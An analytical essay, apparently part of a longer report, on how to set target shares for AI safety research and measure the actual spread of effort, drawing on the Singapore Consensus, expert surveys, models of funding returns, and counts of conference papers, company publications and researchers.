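The people behind the Consensus clearly hoped it would help direct research effort. The Singapore Conference on AI describes prioritising research areas as a key goal of the 2025 meeting. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials call the 2025 text "not merely a list of ideas" and say its three areas deserve "urgent and sustained attention". But the Consensus divides all of technical AI safety research into those three areas, so this amounts to saying that all of it deserves attention. Bengio and colleagues are a little more specific in 2026, saying they want to "surface areas that require more investment".

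Neither edition ranks the topics, proposes a budget or gives any topic a share. In their 2026 conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but then write that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives. The two statements are compatible if the contributors agree about what belongs on the list and disagree about the order. Someone who thinks interpretability matters most and someone who thinks it barely deserves a mention can both accept a list that includes it.

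For most topics, then, "priority" means little more than a place on the list. But in their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three research priorities as critical after the past year: prevention of misuse and resilience to it, the safety of open-weight models, and ways to evaluate, align and control AI that resists oversight. They discuss open-weight models largely as a misuse problem, so two of the three priorities are largely about misuse and one is about loss of control. They don't say that misuse should therefore get twice as much money, or that topics outside the three should get less than they have now.

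A research need can also be urgent without being large. Bengio and colleagues write that better tests for dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". A funder could accept this, spend $500,000 on such tests before the next big model comes out, and still put 40 times as much, $20 million, into ten years of work on mathematical guarantees of safety.

Listing a topic isn't always a recommendation to spend more on it, either. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much unique practical value the most prominent kind of interpretability research offers. They warn that scalable oversight, which studies how weaker systems or people can supervise stronger ones, could make things worse if developers use it to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. They want certain questions about these topics answered, and a funder who simply increased every budget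 would miss that.

Some remarks do concern the amount of research. Bengio and colleagues describe the study of AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". The corresponding passage in the 2025 edition says only that such work is central and very challenging. Song and colleagues cite a survey by Delaney that found too little work on model organisms. These remarks come close to claims about proportion, but they give no figures for either the actual share of research or the right one. Bengio and colleagues say that work on societal effects is neglected because it is forward-looking and deals with whole systems. The neglect may therefore partly reflect low tractability, but the difficulty could also be a good reason to fund better methods.

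The list is more useful for claims about coverage. If a careful count finds nobody working on one of its topics, a critic can point out that a large and varied group of experts thought the topic worth studying. Comparing the two editions also shows where the writers believe the problems have changed, as with open-weight models.

Missing topics are harder to interpret, because the list has a limited scope and headings sometimes disappear without explanation, as happened with corrigibility. A critic who claims that a topic gets too large or too small a share of research has to take the weights from another source, such as a survey in which experts rank the topics.

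### The exclusion of policy research

Both editions cover technical research only. Song and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions alone "will be far from sufficient", and ask policymakers for transparency and reporting rules so that researchers can get the data they need from developers. Both groups left out policy research because of their chosen scope, evidently not because they thought it unimportant.

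This affects any comparison between a budget and the Consensus. Suppose a funder spends $6 million on technical research and $4 million on policy research. If an analyst divides the whole $10 million among the headings of the Consensus, the target for policy is zero and the funder appears to waste 40% of the budget. The comparison only makes sense for the $6 million spent on technical research. It doesn't show whether $4 million is the right amount for policy, which may be the bigger decision.

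The boundary has also become harder to draw since resilience became an area of its own. Bengio and colleagues include strategies for reporting incidents, institutions that would discourage harmful behaviour by AI agents, and research on which measures governments and companies can use to reduce risks. A study that compares laws on incident reporting could count as resilience research or as policy research. If a field produced 200 technical papers and 50 studies of this kind, the share of safety research devoted to such questions would be a fifth or zero, depending on whether the analyst counted those studies.

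## Turning an unranked list into target shares

Suppose an analyst counts 100 papers and finds 60 on misuse of AI, 10 on loss of control and 30 on everything else. The count alone can't show that loss of control gets too little attention, because 10% might be half or twice the share it should get. To call the division disproportionate, the analyst needs target shares, which depend on how heavily each heading should count. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) doesn't rank its topics, so the weights have to come from elsewhere. An analyst can weight every heading equally, use estimates of the harm each risk will do, or ask experts to rate the research topics.

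### Equal weights

Equal-weight targets depend on how the source list is divided, even though they look neutral because the analyst does not have to defend any judgement about importance. When the International AI Safety Report went from 13 risks in 2025 to eight in 2026, an equal-weights target for loss of control would have risen from 7.7% to 12.5%. Giving each of the Report's three categories a third, and then splitting malfunctions evenly between reliability and loss of control, would give a target of 16.7%.

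If loss of control received 10% of research, its share would be above target under the 2025 list and below target under the 2026 list, even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger. Equal weights are good enough for a first look if the analyst divides the list in several ways and distrusts any gap that appears under only one of them.

### Estimates of expected harm

The weights would be more defensible if they reflected how much harm each risk is likely to do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising that effort should go to risks in proportion to expected harm. It also provides estimates that an analyst could use to set these weights.

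Their study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous ratings and reasons. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

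These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes extra precautions. The last two columns show how an analyst would divide a budget among just these five, weighting them first by average severity and then by chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Share by severity | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
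| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 20.1% | 23.4% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 19.8% | 14.2% |

Weighting by the severity column gives almost equal weights, because it averages the labels of the five levels and not the harm they represent. In money, level 3 runs from $1 million to $100 million and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Converting the levels into dollars would put almost all the expected harm in level 5, so the chance of catastrophe is a better weight than average severity. It is still a rough weight, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

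Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Target shares would stay the same if every expert doubled every probability. This exaggeration would distort them only if the experts on some risks exaggerated more than the experts on others, which is possible when each risk has its own group of raters.

The study has no heading for loss of control. The nearest is AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, with a chance of catastrophe of about 17%. An analyst who compared it with weapons and cyberattacks would give misuse 55% of whatever she divided between the two. But the heading for dangerous capabilities covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. If she adds it to misuse, the share of misuse rises to 71%, and if she adds it to loss of control,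 the share of misuse falls to 35%. (Adding the chances like this also counts some of the same catastrophes twice.)

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a second set of estimates, assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, though they did not ask how tractable the risks are. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. They caution that a large fall may just mean that a risk had further to fall, or that efforts were already under way. The first explanation doesn't fit here, since competitive dynamics started lower and fell further. Even so, the experts had to imagine the efforts for themselves, and many may have thought of laws rather than research.

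### The IAPS survey

The 24 risks are harms, like those in the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus lists research topics, and the closest source of weights for these is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which was done for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey* listed 105 technical topics in 20 categories and asked researchers to rate their importance and tractability.

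The survey team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team used as examples of the topics. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, and one worked for a government. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and could skip any topic. Together they made 546 assessments, or about five per topic.

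Respondents rated two statements about each topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the topic's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or an economic impact of more than $10 billion. The second, on tractability, was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They excluded 29 topics that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, which left 76.

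| Topic | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
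| Tests of cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theory. Studies of the mathematics of how neural networks learn came last, with a score of 4.67. But the top five don't settle whether misuse or loss of control should take priority. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern misuse, tests for deception and scheming mainly concern loss of control, and monitoring agents can help with both.

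Security topics often scored well on importance and badly on tractability. Hardening the access controls and interfaces around a model's weights tied for third on importance, at 4.75, but ranked 44th for promise because its tractability was only 2.75. The low tractability scores partly reflect the size of the hypothetical grant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger, multi-year programmes, so a government with $100 million to spend might reasonably use a different ranking from a foundation with $10 million.

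The raters also disagreed widely on some topics, which the average doesn't show. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance, a measure of how widely the answers spread, is about 4 when half the raters choose 1 and the other half 5. For AI architectures that people can verify and rely on, it was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, with 12 raters. Interpretability methods that trace features and circuits inside a model had the next highest variance, followed by data centre security. By contrast, 16 raters largely agreed about detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities, with variances of 0.38 and 0.20. A funder might treat a topic that half the experts consider vital and half useless differently from one that everybody considers fairly good. A small trial grant for the disputed topic could be worthwhile, because it might show which half is right.

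### How easily the ranking changes

Three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all of them gave it a 5 ("strongly agree"). If one had given it a 4 ("agree"), its average importance would be 4.67 and its promise score 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, which would put it third. If one had given it a 3, the score would be 18.42, and the topic would drop to sixth.

More ratings make a score steadier, but one rater can still change the ranking. The detection of hidden capabilities came sixth with a score of 18.59. If one rater had lowered its importance from 4 to 3, it would have scored 18.33 and fallen below the seventh topic, which scored 18.35. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. A critic could fairly cite the survey to show that experts rate dangerous-capability tests above the theory of deep learning.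 But weapons tests scored only 0.03 higher than tests for deception, which is too small a difference to show that experts rate them higher.

Anyone who copies the published list of the 15 most promising topics should check it against the full results. O'Brien and colleagues say that every topic on the list averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 scored 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

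Using promise scores as weights is also a problem because the numbers from 1 to 5 stand for degrees of agreement, and "agree" (4) does not mean twice as much agreement as "disagree" (2). With this numbering, the top topic scores 4.6 times as much as the bottom one. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, it would score 9.75 times as much, and the target shares would be quite different.

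The tractability question is also about money beyond what a topic had in early 2025. A topic that already had all the money it could use should score low, even if it deserved a large share of the total. Promise scores are therefore better suited to a funder choosing the next grant than to an analyst working out how the whole field should divide its effort.

One respondent objected to the top topic because better forecasts of what larger models will be able to do could also help companies build more capable models, which might cancel out the safety benefit. Neither question included an instruction to subtract such side effects.

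### Diffuse harms and the threshold

The definition of severe harm favours research on disasters. If an AI-assisted attack on a power grid costs $11 billion, it clearly counts. If AI-assisted fraudsters take $4,000 each from two million people in a year, the total is $8 billion and falls short, unless a rater adds up several years. The question includes no instruction on whether to add up years, or on whether many small harms can count together at all.

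Some harms, such as sexual deepfakes of children, look small when measured in deaths or dollars. A rater could think these deepfakes are among the worst things people make with AI and still disagree that research to prevent them would reduce "severe harm" as the survey defines it. The same goes for biased decisions, loss of privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives some idea of how much the definition matters. Its severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and false information ranked fifth of the 24 risks. The two studies asked different people about different things, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But $10 billion is not an especially high bar for harm that people do add up. Saeri and colleagues first used it as the lower limit for a catastrophe, then raised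 the limit tenfold after a pilot because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Diffuse harms also had too few raters in the IAPS survey. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 topics, including all 20 in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They suggest that the large number of machine-learning academics among the respondents may have contributed to the shortage of ratings. The missing privacy scores therefore mean only that too few people rated those topics.

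### Importance and cost-effectiveness in AI security

The more recent *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a ranking can change when it accounts for effort and existing work. It draws on consultations with more than 20 experts about how to protect AI systems from attack and how to deal with AI's effects on cybersecurity. At a workshop after five initial interviews, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added projects to a draft list of 60 and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for projects already under way.

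Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the raters had seen. On this scale a few enthusiasts can outweigh a broad consensus. If ten people all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If three rate it 5 and seven rate it 3, it scores 30.7, even though its average on the original scale is lower (3.6 rather than 4). This is reasonable if the enthusiasts really mean that the project is ten times as important as one they would rate 4, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few people.

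They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing projects + 1))

The last factor divides the credit equally among all projects with the same aim, including the new one. If three groups are already writing security standards, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
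| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, and the resource hub, a well-kept public collection of guidance and training materials, ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data while the model is running. On these scores, it is about five times as important as the hub but about a hundredth as cost-effective. In the IAPS survey, too, it scored higher on importance (4.57) than on tractability (3.43). Before Gekker and colleagues merged similar projects, the protocols for auditing AI companies were the only project in the top ten of both rankings.

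An analyst who set target shares by importance would therefore give most of the money to different projects from one who set them by cost-effectiveness. Neither score is itself a target share. The hub may well be the best use of the next $100,000, but a fifth of the field's budget would be far too much to spend on a website.

The counts of existing projects omit confidential work in companies and governments, so some projects may look more neglected than they are. Three of the authors, including Gekker, also have a conflict of interest. They work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and the projects ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness concern these services. Irregular's staff helped design the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and RAND, the research organisation that worked on the agenda with Irregular, asked independent reviewers to look for bias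 in the method and recommendations.

### From weights to shares

To turn even a perfect set of weights into target shares, the analyst has to assume how much good each additional sum of money does, which economists call the returns.

A hypothetical funder has $10 million to divide between research on better ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA and research on interpretability. Screening has a weight of 6 and interpretability 3, because solving screening would avert twice as much harm. (All these numbers are invented.) The best division is again the one where moving a dollar would gain nothing, so the last dollar spent on each has to avert the same amount of harm.

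Returns are **logarithmic** when every doubling of the money buys the same additional benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, expects roughly this pattern in fields with many dissimilar problems, such as research, and reports that data on drug approvals and past research progress support it. The pattern can arise when a problem's difficulty is unknown. If solving the problem is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $10 million and $20 million, each doubling of the budget adds the same chance of solving it.

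With a weight *w* and spending *x*, the harm averted is *w* ln *x* plus a constant, and the next dollar averts *w*/*x*. For two problems this is equal when *x*₁/*x*₂ = *w*₁/*w*₂, so spending has to be proportional to the weights. The target share of a problem is then

*t*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Screening gets $6.7 million and interpretability $3.3 million. Gekker and colleagues' formula implies much the same pattern of returns, because the value of one more project falls in proportion to the number of existing projects. A funder who kept adding projects wherever the score was highest would end up spreading effort roughly in proportion to importance.

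If doubling the money averted twice as large a fraction of the harm for interpretability as for screening, the weights would become 3 × 2 for interpretability and 6 × 1 for screening, and each problem should get $5 million.

**Square-root returns.** Now suppose that the harm averted grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money averts twice as much harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates such a curve with an AI company that halves the share of computing power for research on more capable models, which slows that research only to about 71% of its former pace. The next dollar now averts *w*/(2√*x*), so spending has to be proportional to the square of the weights. The ratio of 6 to 3 becomes 36 to 9, so screening gets $8 million and interpretability $2 million.

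**Returns that run out.** Some problems have a natural limit, because once researchers have solved them there is little left to buy. The formula *w*(1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)) describes this. The harm averted rises towards *w* but never exceeds it, and *k* is the amount of money that averts the first 63% of the harm. Let *k* be $1 million for screening and $4 million for interpretability. The next million averts harm at a rate of (*w*/*k*)e^(−*x*/*k*), so the best division satisfies

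6e^(−*x*) = ¾e^(−(10 − *x*)/4)

where *x* is the spending on screening in millions. Taking logarithms gives 1.25*x* = ln 8 + 2.5, and *x* is about 3.7. The problem that is twice as important should get only $3.7 million, and interpretability should get the other $6.3 million.

This division averts 8.23 units of harm out of a possible 9. Dividing the money in proportion to importance averts 7.69, because screening gets about $3 million that it can hardly use. Even an equal split would avert more than the proportional one, at 8.10.

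| Returns | Screening | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Square root | $8.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Running out, with *k* of 1 and 4 | $3.7 million | $6.3 million |

An area's share depends on assumptions about what money buys as well as on its importance, which is why the shares in the example differed even though the weights were the same. When returns diminish, the share also depends on the size of the budget. With $2 million, the funder should spend everything on screening, because the first dollars do the most good there. Screening's share should fall to 53% with $5 million and to 28% with $20 million.

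People disagree about the shape of returns even where they have data. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit on how many grants one scientist could hold, arguing that extra money for one laboratory brings diminishing returns. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, objected that the agency's charts did not show this, because they used logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Suppose a laboratory publishes 1 paper with $1 million, 4 with $2 million and 12 with $4 million. The first doubling of money quadruples its output and the second only triples it, so the line on such a chart flattens. But returns are increasing, since the second million dollars adds three papers and the next two million add an average of four per million.

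Most topics in AI safety don't have even disputed data of this kind. An analyst who can't defend one curve can still calculate the target under several and report the range. For screening, the target ranges from 37% to 80%, so a critic who found that screening received half the money would have to argue for one of the curves before calling that too much or too little.

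## Counting the research that is actually done

Nobody keeps a complete record of AI safety research, so anyone measuring how much effort goes to each problem has to use a proxy, such as papers, money, researchers or computing power. The results can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

Suppose six engineers at an AI company spend a year building a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about weapons. Their salaries and computing cost $5 million, and the company publishes nothing about the filter. In the same year, a doctoral student with a $50,000 grant publishes three papers on interpretability. The student accounts for all of the papers, a seventh of the people and about 1% of the spending. An analyst who counted only papers would conclude that nobody was working on misuse.

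Papers are the easiest of the four to count, because conferences publish their proceedings, and most of the evidence concerns them.

### Two narrow counts of papers

In 2026 researchers classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

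Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Silva defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. This definition is deliberately narrower than the scope of the International AI Safety Report, to match the one AI companies use in their own safety frameworks. Work on social bias in a chatbot therefore usually counts as ethics rather than safety, and work on the robustness of a small image classifier counts as reliability.

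The classification had two stages. In the first, a language model kept every paper that might be about safety or ethics, including doubtful cases. In the second, another model with longer instructions judged how central that concern was to each paper, and Silva dropped the papers in which it was only a side note. This reduced the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Without the second stage, which is the less reliable of the two, the count would have been 45% higher. When a model from a different family repeated the second stage, the two models agreed on 85% of the papers. Most papers pass, however, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One author then read the 34 disputed papers and agreed with the original label on 29.

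The table compares the largest topics in the two counts with four smaller ones that often come up in arguments about which research is neglected. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, and adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
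| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

For 2025 alone, the two counts give nearly the same share of safety papers, 6.1% and 6.4%. This agreement is only limited evidence that the shares are accurate, because the counts cover many of the same papers, use almost the same four classes and rely on models from the same family.

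The two counts agree less about individual topics. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25% of safety papers in both, but red-teaming is well ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. The models evidently drew the line between the two topics in different places, so whether adversarial robustness gets 6% of research or 13% depends mostly on where that line fell.

The four small topics add up to 28 papers (1.3%) in Silva's count and 101 (4.3%) in the three-conference count. The difference may be partly due to timing, since 43% of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2026, a year that Silva leaves out. It may also be because Silva has two topics that the other count lacks, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and audits (13). The model in the other count had to put such papers under another topic, and dangerous-capability evaluations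 would be an obvious place. Silva also leaves out workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where someone with a new test for dangerous capabilities might well publish it.

Silva treats the 28 papers as all of the field's research on catastrophic risk, which seems too strict. Some of the 113 papers on scalable oversight may help to prevent loss of control, and some of the 422 on red-teaming may concern requests for help with weapons. The 28 papers are good evidence that four topics are rare at these conferences, but they don't show how much research bears on catastrophic risk.

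Silva mainly wanted to find out how safety research treats racism. Of the 2,182 safety papers, Silva found eight that mention race and none that names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the definition puts most research on bias in the ethics class, as Silva acknowledges. But the choice of class can't explain all of it. Silva coded vocabulary separately from class, and of the 254 papers in either class that focus on race, only three have abstracts that describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Counting papers can't determine whether a yardstick for safety research should include such harms.

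### Why one count gives 6% and another 12%

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) report about twice that share for 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. More than 2,000 of some 18,000 papers, or about 12%, concerned AI safety by their criteria.

The main difference is the definition of safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard's safety keywords include general terms such as "harm", "threat" and "jailbreak", and terms for specific harms such as toxic language, unfairness, crime and misinformation. They would therefore count papers on chatbots' factual accuracy and on gender stereotypes as safety, while Silva would classify the first as reliability and the second normally as ethics.

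Silva's figures give some idea of how much this matters. At the seven machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, 6.4% of the papers were on safety and 4.2% on ethics. Adding them gives 10.6%, which closes most of the gap between 6.4% and 12%. But these can't be exactly the same papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted, because Silva's ethics class includes much work on privacy, for which they list no keyword, and leaves out most work on factual accuracy, for which they list several.

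The count also depends on the method. A keyword search can pick up a paper that mentions harm once in its abstract, whereas Silva dropped papers with only a passing interest in safety. Some keywords are also ambiguous, such as "risk", which in statistics can mean the average error a model is trained to reduce. Chalkidis and Søgaard narrowed their search terms to avoid such mistakes, but they had too many papers to check the results by hand, and they say they care more about general trends than precise numbers.

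The trends also differ. In the three-conference count, safety grew sixfold, from 1.0% of papers in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that it grew by about a third over the same years, from about 9% to about 12%. Both can be right, because the broader definition includes older subjects that were already well established. In Silva's data, ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total from 2020 to 2025, and a count that combines a steady subject with a fast-growing one will grow more slowly than a count of the fast-growing one alone.

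Silva also compared labels with those in an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification. Of the 1,882 papers compared, all of which Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first stage put only 27% under safety and the rest under reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%). The two teams therefore disagreed about most of these papers, although both said they were counting AI safety research.

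The right definition of AI safety research depends on which consensus document is the yardstick. The International AI Safety Report lists reliability as a risk, so an analyst who compares research with it needs to count papers on unreliable chatbots. A narrower count would make reliability look neglected only because it excluded those papers.

### Ten papers on cognition and mental health

Chalkidis and Søgaard focus mainly on harms to users' minds, including deskilling, where people lose abilities they have handed over to AI, and addiction to chatbots. Among the 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition or mental health. They found only two on addiction and none on deskilling. They also searched the technical documents that seven AI companies published about their models between 2022 and 2025, and found that these subjects received much less attention than toxic language,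 weapons or factual errors.

They conclude that the technical community has overlooked these harms. This is convincing as a claim about that community, because even if the search had missed nine out of ten papers on these harms, there would be only 100 among the 18,000.

Much of the evidence that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite for the harms comes from outside the conferences they counted, so their count does not show that hardly anyone studies the subject. A study of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, and a survey of critical thinking among office workers appeared at a conference on human-computer interaction. A funder deciding whether to support research on deskilling would have to search those places too.

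Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the pattern. Companies first address the harms the law requires them to, and they have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. A violent image is easier to detect than the slow loss of a skill, which may only become visible over many conversations. Academics like projects that lead quickly to publications, and many follow the industry's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list is based heavily on their own perception, and their counts do not test it.

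### What companies publish and what they keep

Conference counts reveal little about who does the research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help pick out those on safety and reliability. Their broad definition covers technical and policy research on reducing harm or making models more reliable, before or after a product's release.

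They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The table's row for "all" generative AI papers leaves these out, and its four numbers add up to exactly 9,439. When the safety papers are included in the totals, they make up 11.5% of the universities' papers and 15.1% of the companies'. Using the "all" row as the total would incorrectly give 13.0% and 17.8%.

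Strauss and colleagues' overall share is 12.5%, close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%, but the similarity is a coincidence because the two shares have different denominators. Strauss and colleagues use generative AI papers from eleven institutions over five years, while Chalkidis and Søgaard use everything that appeared at a group of conferences in one year.

For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. By this measure, universities produced more than twice as many generative AI papers as companies (3,578 against 1,527), but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000. Weighting papers by citations would therefore give the companies most of the credit. However, citations measure influence,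 and a highly cited paper may have taken less work than one with few citations.

Company papers concentrate on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on eight subjects that matter once people use a product, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These made up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. As with the ten papers on cognition, the keyword search may have missed papers that use other words.

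These counts include only work that companies chose to publish. Strauss and colleagues see signs of a general fall in publications between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They point to reports that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and to its shift from pure research towards building the Gemini models. If a company stops publishing but keeps all its researchers, its paper count will fall to zero even if they do as much research as before.

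These counts also omit a good deal of what companies publish. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the roughly 60-page documents that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, and conferences do not publish them. Strauss and colleagues also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and suspect their data lack an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations.

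Even for published papers, how much credit a company gets depends on the counting rule. In the three-conference count, authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, but the company led only 42. The rest include papers that university researchers or fellows on training programmes wrote with help from someone at the company. Counting by lead institution makes the companies' contribution look small, while counting by any affiliation gives a company full credit for a paper even if only one employee contributed.

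Research on some topics is probably more likely to go unpublished than research on others. A company has good reason not to publish the details of a test for bioweapons knowledge, or of a filter that attackers would like to evade. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that academics often lack the datasets needed to study malicious use. The one to three papers on biological risk at the big conferences are therefore compatible with a large amount of work inside companies and governments. Work on loss of control may also go unpublished, since a company might not want to publicise what its models did in internal tests. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell whether the published record understates work on biological risk more than work on loss of control.

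### Researchers and computing power

Counting people would avoid some of these problems, because an engineer who publishes nothing still counts as one person. But it is hard to find out what everyone does. Arb Research gives rough estimates for 2025 in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one.

| Research topic | Estimated full-time equivalents |
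|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Safeguards around models in use | 100 or more |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 |
| Control | 5–50 |

The ranges are too wide to support most comparisons. For example, control could have five times as many people as the removal of dangerous knowledge (50 versus 10) or a tenth as many (5 versus 50). Arb Research says its reviewers were not specialists in most of the topics, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

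The first row raises the problem of definition again. The people in it work mainly on the teams that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of their work makes the product better as well as safer. Arb Research puts their number at more than 500 "in some sense". Counting all of them adds that many people to the safety workforce, while counting only those whose main goal is to prevent harm might add a few dozen.

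These estimates can't show whether more staff work on misuse than on loss of control. Arb Research set out to cover work on preventing unintended harm from future AI systems. It mostly left out misuse, policy and societal resilience, although some of the safeguards it lists also block misuse.

The review is more useful as a check on the conference counts. For control, it lists 22 papers, posts and other pieces of work, nearly all from a single year. The three-conference count has nine control papers in eight years, and Silva's has two in six years. Some of the 22 may have appeared at a conference under a different label, but others are blog posts or sketches of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Citing only the conference figures would make control look more neglected than it is, though a field with at most 50 full-time people is certainly small.

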